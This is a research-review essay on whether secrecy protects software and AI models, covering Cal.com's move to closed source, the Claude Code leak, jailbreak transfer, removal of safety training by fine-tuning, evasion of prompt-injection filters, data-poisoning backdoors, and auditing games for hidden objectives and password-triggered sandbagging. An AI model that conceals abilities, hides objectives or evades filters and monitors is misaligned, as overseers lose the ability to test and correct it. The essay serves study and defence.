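Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its main code in April 2026 after developing its product in the open for five years. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, co-founder Bailey Pumfleet argues that finding flaws used to take a skilled hacker a lot of time, but anyone can now have an AI model search public code systematically. He compares open code to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault." Different AI scanners also report different flaws, so the company could not tell when its code was safe. It left hobbyists an open edition called Cal.diy and hopes to reopen the main code one day.

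Pumfleet does not mention a flaw that the company had recently fixed. OSV's *CVE-2026-23478* (2026), published that January, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 because it let an attacker into any user's account. The US government's assessment from the following day, which GCVE's *CVE-2026-23478* (2026) reproduces, records no exploitation.

In the fullest reply, Discourse (2026), which makes open-source forum software, argues that AI models don't need source code to find bugs because they can work from compiled programs and running services. FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* gives the example of a model that reconstructed a 1986 Apple program from its machine code and found a bug.

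That example doesn't fit Cal.com very well, because the model had the whole program to examine. Cal.com's server code stays on the company's own machines. Outsiders can read what the service sends to their browsers and probe the rest, but they have no copy of the server code to analyze. Even Aitel, who considered Swire's arguments for secrecy weak, made an exception for web applications. Cal.com is therefore close to the best case for closing code.

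Discourse's stronger argument is that defenders can use the same scanners. One of its monthly releases fixed 50 security issues that an OpenAI model had found over several days, and a full scan cost about $50 on a subscription. Cal.com can scan its closed code too, but it loses help from outsiders. Hundreds of outsiders have contributed security patches to Discourse. Discourse nevertheless paused its cash rewards because AI had made flaws so easy to find that it could no longer judge the payments fairly.

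Pumfleet gave a better reason in May, in a conference discussion transcribed in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (apenwarr, 2026). Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Cal.com was not among them, so it could not prepare by testing its software with a model that might be able to break it. The head of the networking company Tailscale, who shared the stage, was more hopeful. He said that most software had never had a security review and that AI could now review every change. His optimism depends on defenders getting the strongest models before attackers do, which Pumfleet doubted would happen for companies like Cal.com.

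Others questioned Cal.com's motive. Discourse suspected that competition and investors mattered more than security, and It's FOSS wondered in *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* whether AI was a scapegoat. It's FOSS also noted that Cal.com had already rewritten its login and data-handling systems privately, so the public code no longer matched the running service. Closing the repository protected the newer parts, but anyone can still study old copies of the rest.

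If Cal.com had stayed open, it would probably have received many AI-assisted reports and had to fix flaws quickly, as Discourse did. No one knows whether its customers would have suffered more break-ins, and later records of flaws won't show it. In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-63768* (2026) listed a medium-severity flaw in the open Cal.diy, but Cal.com does not have to publish the flaws it finds on its own servers. The closed product will therefore tend to have fewer published flaws, whether or not it is safer.

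### Claude Code: an accidental release

Claude Code is a program that lets Anthropic's models edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic mistakenly included its source code, about 512,000 lines, in a public release. The leak exposed the software that gives the model its tools and enforces limits on what it may do. It did not include any model's weights (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Anthropic withdrew the release, but The Hacker News (2026) counted more than 82,000 copies of a single public repository that held the code.

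Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* reported within days of the leak that the program could silently ignore users' rules forbidding certain commands. The leaked code also showed that Anthropic had already written a working version of the check but had not switched it on for the public, which outsiders could not easily have learned otherwise. By April 4 Anthropic seemed to have fixed the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) adds that the model had refused to run some of the obviously malicious commands in Adversa's tests, so the faulty check was not the only protection.

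Here, exposure led to a quick repair. Researchers also found serious flaws without a leak. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes vulnerabilities that Check Point Research had disclosed in February and Anthropic had patched. Because Claude Code runs on its users' computers, anyone could already study the finished program, but outsiders can't do this with the software on Cal.com's servers. OpenAI deliberately publishes the source code of its competing product, Codex.

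Criminals made more immediate use of public interest in the leak than of the leaked code. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* found that within 24 hours they were offering fake copies that installed password-stealing software. Trend Micro checked 104 code repositories with related names that had appeared within a week of the leak, and confirmed that two were spreading malware. The same criminals had probably been imitating other popular programs since February. Anthropic itself apparently registered five package names that appeared in the leaked code, according to a later report in The Hacker News, although the registrations had first looked like preparation for an attack.

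If Anthropic had published the code deliberately, "leaked" versions would likely have made poor bait because people could have gone to an official copy. But the criminals would probably have used something else, since they also imitated programs that anyone could download legally. If the code had stayed secret, the faulty check might have lasted longer. Trend Micro treats attacks based on flaws in the leaked code as a longer-term risk, and a careful attacker who had found such a flaw would not advertise it.

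The leak did weaken one defence, a feature in the code that fed false information to competitors who recorded Claude Code's traffic to copy the model. Like Swire's hidden pit, the feature works best against people who don't know about it. Anthropic can replace it, just as it could repair the faulty check in its next release, but a new release could not have undone a leak of the model's weights.

### The cases nobody hears about

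Famous cases are not a fair sample of open and closed systems. The weakness in TETRA became known because three researchers had the money, skill and patience to take a radio apart. A secret cipher that nobody has publicly analysed has no case history, whether it is secure or an intelligence agency has been reading its traffic for years. Secret systems make the news mostly when they fail, which makes secrecy look worse than it is. But failures that stay hidden make it look better, and there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

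Open projects have hidden failures too. The xz backdoor was found because it slowed down logins, and a better-made one could still be running somewhere. Case histories also leave out the thousands of small projects that publish their code and attract no saboteurs or reviewers.

Even well-documented cases differ in more than secrecy. TETRA and HAWK also differ in their decade, their purpose and the tools available to the people who studied them. Measuring the effect of secrecy alone would require attacking the same system twice, once with its internals visible and once without. Researchers can do this with an AI model, but it is hardly possible with a police radio network.

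## Experiments on what attackers gain from a model's internals

To measure how much secrecy protects an AI model, a researcher could attack the model through its normal interface, attack it again with access to its internals, and compare the success rates. Most published experiments only approximate this. They compare different models or different kinds of attack, and they define success in different ways.

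*Activation Surgery* (2026), which describes an attack on models' internal states, warns that many studies count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it is vague or useless. In its own tests, trying up to three variants of each request by hand raised the success rate for questions about cyberattacks from 39.8% to 69.1%, but the answers did not necessarily become more useful. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, adds that a model can look safe because it is too weak to carry out a disguised request. Small differences in results between studies therefore mean little.

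### Better inputs

An attacker with the weights, unlike one with black-box access, can calculate the gradient, which shows how small changes to an input would change the output. This is a great advantage in attacking programs that recognise images. Language models are harder to attack this way because text consists of separate words, and changing one can have large and unpredictable effects.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable". Against one safeguard, the paper's gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, but an attack that did not use gradients succeeded 98% of the time. Zingg and colleagues cite experiments in which white-box attacks beat the best black-box ones, but the attackers in those experiments interfered with the model while it ran rather than using its weights to write a better input.

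Black-box attackers can improve their chances by trying again. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user. In developers' own tests, attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success, and an attacker with fifty tries would succeed 97% of the time.

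A closed model's developer might block an attacker's account long before the fiftieth try. So for this kind of attack, the weights seem to help attackers more by making attempts private and unlimited than by making each one better, in line with Swire's model.

### Carrying attacks over to closed models

Publishing one model's weights could also weaken models whose weights are secret. An attacker can perfect an input that gets harmful answers from an open model, then use it on a closed one. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that this worked on ChatGPT, Claude and other commercial models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested four closed models of that time and put the effect at around 24% on a measure of how useful the harmful answers would be.

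More recent results are mixed. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that an input refined on Vicuna, a small open model, succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models, though these were also old by 2026. *JailBound* (2026) tested attacks developed on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models against many other models. The average success rate ranged from 24% to 57% on ten Llama and Qwen models. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the hardest to attack, and Google's Gemini models fell between these two groups.

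An attack's success on other models also depends on which open model it was developed on. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks refined on stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, but attacks refined on smaller models did not necessarily work on stronger ones. If this holds generally, every release of a more capable open model gives attackers a better model for developing attacks. *JailBound* fits this pattern only partly, since the highest of those ten averages was for a Qwen model larger than the one the attacks came from. Both models belonged to the same family, which may have helped the attacks transfer.

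Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation of which attacks carry over. Suppose a model's output is

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where x is the input, φ(x) is the list of internal states it produces, and w is the set of weights that turns those states into an output. Now take a second model that gives the same output for every input but has its internal states rotated in a random direction. An attack on the input does exactly the same harm to both models. An attack that changes the internal states directly does not, because the same change now points in a different direction. The harm to the second model, as a share of the harm to the first, averages about

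√(2 / (πH))

in size, where H is the number of internal states. If H is 4,096, this is 1.2%, and the change is as likely to push the output the wrong way for the attacker as the right way.

The experiments mostly agreed with the theory, even though real models don't compute identical functions. Gupta and colleagues built attacks on the internal states of eight language models and found that an attack made for one model rarely worked on another, unless the two models' internal states were closely aligned. They also tested text attacks on models that handle both images and text. These attacks transferred with success rates from 0 to 100%, and seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model.

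Publishing a model therefore exposes it to attacks on its internal states, but probably doesn't expose unrelated closed models. A closed model that is a modified version of an open one is at greater risk, because its internal states may still be similar enough to the open model's for both kinds of attack to work on it.

### Removing safeguards by fine-tuning

Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing ordinary harmful requests, so they don't need a clever input. This is the largest advantage that the weights give an attacker. In a 2023 experiment cited by Zingg and colleagues, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. The largest model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

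Calling this a software bug would be misleading because the person running the system wants the protection gone, as with a jailbreak but unlike with the NGINX flaw. The developer also can't fix it by correcting an error, because the freedom to retrain a model is one of the main reasons to publish it. A single skilled person can remove the protection and share the result with everyone else, as people have already done with many open models.

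Some closed models have the same weakness. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. They never saw the weights, so the danger comes from being able to change a model rather than inspect it. OpenAI could respond by screening the examples that customers upload or by closing the service, but a developer can do neither once people have downloaded a model.

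### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Without safeguards, the harm a model can do depends on its capabilities. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released version of a model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker would modify the released version first.

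"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" describes OpenAI's tests of how dangerous an attacker could make its open-weight model gpt-oss. The researchers assumed the attacker had expert staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did about as well as before on general tests. They then trained separate versions to be better at biology, with access to a web browser, and at hacking, with 264 practice challenges.

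The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to stand in for a jailbroken closed model.

| Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before fine-tuning | Large gains on many tests, partly because it stopped refusing | At most a slight gain, within the margin of error |
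| OpenAI o3 | Worse on three of four in-house tests and one point better on the fourth; about equal on outside tests | No better on any test |
| Other open models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |

The released model scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it always refused to answer. After fine-tuning removed these refusals, it scored higher than human experts. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

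OpenAI calls a model's capability in biology "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either biology or hacking. Before releasing the model, OpenAI also looked at whether it would add much to what people could already download. Another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

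The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added in biology, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools. But they may not have brought out gpt-oss's full capabilities, because their training data was fairly small and they did not try training it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product, though an outside organisation, SecureBio, worked with it on some of the biology tests.

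The study's method will stay useful longer than its conclusion. All the models in the study failed the most realistic hacking tests unless they had hints, but in 2026 CAISI tested an open model that would develop working attacks on known flaws. Wallace and colleagues also recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well as the risk each release adds, because open models can become very dangerous through a series of releases that are each only slightly more dangerous than the last.

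### Making weights safer to release

One way to protect published weights from misuse is to remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and fine-tuning cannot restore it. Bengio and colleagues report evidence that this resists misuse better than other methods. It seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. Zingg and colleagues, writing a year later, still count such filtering among the few safeguards that remain effective after release.

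OpenAI had less success with filtering. It cut several sets of biology data for gpt-oss roughly in half, but the model did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. This is weak evidence against filtering, since a model can learn a lot from the remaining half, but it suggests that a developer has to remove nearly everything, which is hard with so much data. Removing all material useful for hacking would also make the model worse at programming, which is much of what customers pay for. A model that can search the web may also find some of the information that was filtered out.

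Another approach is to train a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge ("unlearning") or to resist later fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues report that people could reverse unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that simpler attacks, which involve no further training, could get around safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning because the harmful knowledge was still in the model. The paper proposes a method that reduced the success of both kinds of attack. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) deals with defences that wear away if the attacker keeps training.

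These methods are hard to rank because their inventors test them in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in the field and offers a common set of nine attacks, which it applies to 21 open-weight models. A common test is useful, but a new method could do well against those nine attacks and fail against a different one.

Some researchers have tried to let people run a model without giving them its real weights. TaylorMLP, a 2024 scheme, instead publishes numbers calculated from the weights. A model run from these numbers gives the same answers as the original but up to eight times more slowly, which is meant to discourage large-scale abuse. Yang, Tang and colleagues recovered the original weights from the published numbers (*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, 2025).

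They also defined two goals for such a scheme. The weaker goal is that nobody can recover the weights, and the stronger is that nobody can run the model faster than the scheme allows. Yang and colleagues prove that a scheme that meets the stronger goal also meets the weaker one, provided that recovering the weights would be quick, because anyone who recovered them could run the original model at full speed. TaylorMLP failed to meet the weaker goal, so it fails to meet the stronger one too. A scheme that met the weaker goal could still fail to meet the stronger one if an attacker sped up the released version by quantization, which means storing its numbers less precisely.

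Cryptographic methods can let people use a model without seeing its weights, with mathematical guarantees. But they take orders of magnitude more time and computing power than running the model normally, which is too much for most uses. Even a perfect scheme would protect only the weights. It would make fine-tuning difficult, but users could still try as many jailbreaks as they liked in private.

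### Training data and filters

If a developer publishes its training data, attackers can look for kinds of input that the safety training hardly covered. Zingg and colleagues think this would save attackers effort, but their evidence is indirect. The experiments they cite show that models are easier to attack where safety training data is scarce. These experiments don't compare attackers who have read the data with attackers who haven't. An attacker without the data can find the same gaps by trial and error.

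Knowing how a developer filters its training data is more clearly useful to an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can be enough. The attacker has to get them past the filter, and Zingg and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers who knew the filter evaded it. This is a problem for developers of fully transparent models, because filtering the data is one of the few protections that still works after the weights are released, and publishing the filter makes it easier to evade.

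Filters that screen a model's inputs have a similar problem, but secrecy may protect them less. Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters meant to catch prompt injections. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against three, including Google's Model Armor, which is not public, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. In each case the attackers could see the filter's decision and its confidence score. A company can hide the score, but users can often tell when a request has been blocked. Keeping Model Armor private did not prevent these attacks, but four filters are too few to establish a general rule.

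In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular text, such as someone's medical record, was in a model's training data. Zingg and colleagues report that these attacks are only marginally stronger on open-weight models than on closed ones. They are generally weak against large general-purpose models, open or closed, but work better on fine-tuned models. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records therefore has more reason to worry than the developer of the original model. If the developer publishes the training data, anyone can search it for the record without needing an attack.

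### Defences that only seemed to work

A developer can also keep the design of its defences secret, though whether that helps is an old question in machine learning. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences for image-recognition programs, all accepted at a leading conference. Seven appeared to work because they interfered with the gradient that attackers normally follow, which made standard attacks fail. The researchers then designed attacks for each of the seven, and broke six completely and one partly.

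In the 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and others told researchers to assume that the attacker knows the defence and has designed an attack against it. If a test uses uninformed attackers, researchers can't tell whether an attack failed because the defence is strong or because the attacker tried the wrong thing, and the person who built the defence will naturally prefer the first explanation.

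Many researchers stopped following this advice when they turned to language models. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, write that defences for language models were being tested less well than those for image recognition had been a decade earlier. Developers often reused fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues took 12 recent defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and adapted their attacks to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences against prompt injection let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a standard list but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

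They also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selection of the tasks, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded on every one. The humans often had little information about the system they were attacking. A public-facing defence has to withstand its most inventive attacker, and a large enough crowd will probably include someone who can break it without knowing its design.

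These results show that the defences can fail, but don't measure how often that would happen in practice. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attacks a lot of computing power, which many real attackers lack. The researchers still think filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

One of the 12 defences gives a rough measure of how much secrecy itself helps. MELON, which protects AI agents from prompt injection, relies on a step hidden from the attacker. Without any information about the design, an automated attack succeeded 76% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attack full details of the design, it succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore raised the share of attacks that MELON stopped from 5% to 24%, which is a real benefit, especially if each failed attempt might get the attacker caught. But a company that relied on MELON's secrecy would still have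 been vulnerable to about three quarters of these attacks.

Secrecy can thus slow attackers down, but it can also keep the maker from learning that a defence is weak. A company can avoid the second effect without publishing anything. Nasr and colleagues recommend that AI companies tell their human testers about every defence in the system, which they can do in confidence. Yang and colleagues could analyse TaylorMLP without asking anyone, because its design was public. If a company's safeguards are secret, informed testing happens only when the company arranges it, and an attacker who gets through has no reason to report the weakness.

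## Experiments on what auditors gain from a model's internals

Auditors look for flaws so that someone can fix them or decide not to rely on the model. Some of these flaws don't involve outside attackers. For example, a model might secretly favour someone's interests or deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. This makes such flaws harder to catch by testing only the model's answers. An auditor who can also see the weights and internal states might notice flaws that the answers don't reveal.

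### The argument for deeper access

At the start of 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models mostly had black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors needed more access. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so black-box tests can find faults but can't rule them out.

One example is a model that might change its answers to suit the user's politics. With black-box access, an auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, ask the same questions, and compare the answers. Even if the answers match, the model may still behave differently on questions the auditor didn't think of. With access to the internal states, the auditor can train a classifier on them to tell which kind of user the model is talking to. If no classifier succeeds, the model probably doesn't represent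 the user's politics and so can't adapt to them. This is stronger evidence than matching answers, though a classifier can also fail because it is a poor one.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to be able to fine-tune a model, which can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. They want auditors to see what they call outside-the-box information too, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

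*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum any audit needs, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system under review and works whatever the system's internals are. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

Casper and colleagues reviewed techniques that need white-box access, but they did not test whether auditors who use them find more problems. They expected white-box access to produce stronger attacks, which auditors could use to find a model's weak points. That argument has weakened since Nasr and colleagues found that gradient attacks on language models were still unreliable.

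### Four teams and a hidden objective

Auditing games test such claims. One team trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can check the teams' findings, which is rarely possible in a real audit.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it not to reveal this objective. Of the four teams that investigated, the three with both the weights and the training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

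The winners had access to both the model's weights and its training data, which the losers lacked, so their success isn't clear support for white-box access alone. They got clues from the model's internal states, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, attributes their success largely to samples of the training data. With only four teams, the game can't show how the winners would have done with the weights alone. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data secret, so if the data provided the decisive clues, an ordinary open-weight release would leave them out.

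### Catching models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game in which one team prepared five models. Two sandbagged by imitating a much weaker model on some or all tests unless the input contained a hidden password. The other three performed at their full ability, but two of them had distracting habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages.

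The auditors had the weights of all five models, a small model they knew to be honest, and 160 working hours. In a second phase, they had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
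| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

They judged one of the five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They probably exaggerated their confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.

In the first phase, the auditors mainly read the models' answers and tried different prompts. They concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Yew was a copy of their small honest model, padded with layers that did nothing. The padding made it look like a large model, so its ordinary mistakes seemed deliberate.

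They also used probes, which are simple classifiers for internal states. To build one, they told a model to pretend to be honest or dishonest, followed this with a true or false statement, and recorded the internal states as a long list of numbers, h. They then fitted a list of coefficients, c, and a constant, b, so that the score

s = c · h + b

was high for the dishonest examples and low for the honest ones. Finally, they averaged the score over the model's test answers and compared the result with its average in ordinary conversations.

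A high score means only that the internal states look more like those from the dishonest examples, which can happen for reasons other than dishonesty. Baobab and Oak got many spurious high scores because of their double negatives, as the team that trained them had hoped. Maple looked suspicious because the auditors had compared it with too few ordinary conversations, and the effect later disappeared with a larger set. Oak's probe did not work at all, which the auditors discovered when they told Oak to underperform and the score did not rise.

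The probes were right about Cedar, whose scores were high on many different tests. But the auditors couldn't be sure what the probes had picked up, so they gave the results little weight. Taylor and colleagues think relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better judgements. White-box access gave these auditors useful evidence, but they had no good way to tell it from the false alarms.

Fine-tuning the models worked better. After the auditors fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct solution, its scores improved so much that they changed their minds about it. The same method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the hacking test where it was sandbagging, but the auditors ran out of time to try it. Fine-tuning can bring out a hidden ability, but a higher score doesn't prove that the model was hiding it, because honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab, an honest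 model, gained 10 points on a science test, which kept it under suspicion.

Auditors need to be able to change the model for this, but they don't need their own copy of the weights. A developer could offer fine-tuning on its own servers, as OpenAI has done for customers. The game involved only one team of auditors, and the sandbagging models had been trained directly to underperform. A model that had to reason before deciding to underperform might be easier to catch.

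### Listing what a model represents

A probe is useful only to an auditor who already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to list whatever a model is representing. It is a second, smaller network that turns the internal states h into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed pattern of internal states, called a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalizes the network for rebuilding h badly and for using many features at once, which pushes it to represent each internal state with a few features that recur across many texts. A person or another model then reads the passages where a feature is strongest and labels it. One early sparse autoencoder split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for legal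 language, DNA sequences and Hebrew text.

The auditor gets a list of labelled features that were active while the model wrote its answer. This list can be misleading. The features only approximately reconstruct the model's internal states, so the part that matters may be missing. A label may also be wrong or too broad, and a feature can be active without influencing the answer.

Training sparse autoencoders for a large model takes a lot of work, so some companies publish ready-made ones. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers its open Gemma models, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, has released a set for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Both sandbaggers were modified versions of that Llama model, so Taylor and colleagues tried Goodfire's set on them after the game. They found active features for programming errors, hedging and refusals. But when they gave the original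 Llama the same tests, its most active feature was for refusing unethical requests, even though it had not refused anything. An auditor who saw this could easily have accused an honest model of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues could not agree on how much the tool would have helped.

### Fifty-six models and an AI auditor

Games with human teams are slow, and nobody can play the same one twice. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the humans with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and had been trained not to admit it. The agent could make ten guesses. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

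The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat window. The three best tools were all black-box, with success rates of 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. With each tool, a second AI model wrote many varied inputs and the agent received all the results.

The effect of white-box tools depended on how the target had acquired its flaw and how thoroughly it had learned to conceal the flaw. The table compares average success rates with white-box tools and with the chat window alone.

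| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

White-box tools thus helped most where the audit was easiest. In one such case, a model was biased against laws regulating AI. The agent discovered the bias in one of 16 attempts with the chat window and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask the right questions. It succeeded in 14 attempts with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

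Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped find this. One black-box tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model kept inventing users from Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts.

Extra information sometimes made the agent worse at auditing. Some tools changed the target's internal states to make it more honest, but this led it to report faults it didn't have. The agent then wasted time on them. In another case, a sparse autoencoder showed features for programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

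The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model available in late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need less help to use their tools. The best black-box tools work outside the usual chat format, which many commercial services don't let customers do, so the result doesn't quite favor the access that ordinary customers have. A developer could let auditors work outside that format without showing them any weights.

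### Planted flaws and natural ones

All these games use planted flaws, usually created by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. This may leave unusually clear traces. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or false beliefs about baking cakes. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

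The success of four white-box tools at revealing a quirk varied greatly with the training method, the quirk and the original model. Quirks were often harder to uncover when the researchers mixed them into part of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise. They were harder still to uncover after distillation into another model. A tool that does well in an auditing game may therefore do much worse in a real audit.

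Szablewski and colleagues had to repeat part of the original training with altered data to mix in the quirks. They could do this because they used OLMo, a fully transparent model. This is one clear benefit of publishing training data and code, though it helps researchers testing audit methods more than people auditing OLMo itself.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similar variation in models with planted medical biases. All three white-box methods in the study helped an AI auditor when the bias concerned race, but changing the model's internal states made the auditor less successful when the bias concerned age.

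In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in models without planting flaws in them. They ran the models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a simple piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called two numbers "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts. The original names had led the model to assume a range that the arithmetic didn't produce.

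They then asked another AI model to predict whether such a change would alter the behaviour. Sometimes the model was given only the conversation, and sometimes it could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a third tool that describes internal states in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected the two. The third tool's outputs stated the connection in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one.

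The tools in this experiment could read internal states but not change them, so the result doesn't cover methods that change them. Still, Karvonen and colleagues found the real causes by editing prompts and counting the results, which requires only black-box access.

### Reading single neurons

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because they thought single neurons were unreadable. Neurons are small units that make up much of a language model, and their activations are among the model's internal states. Neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several concepts into each neuron. In 2023, a project at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

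Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at Goodfire, changed his mind in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he examined Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and estimated that about 90% of these units had one main job and 7% had two related ones. He and his colleagues did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be concepts that had broadened. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

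In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model helps produce the same name, "John", for two subjects with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

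A companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether this is useful for safety work. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original, which could help an auditor find hidden behaviours. Individual neurons also recognised harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as a classifier trained for the task.

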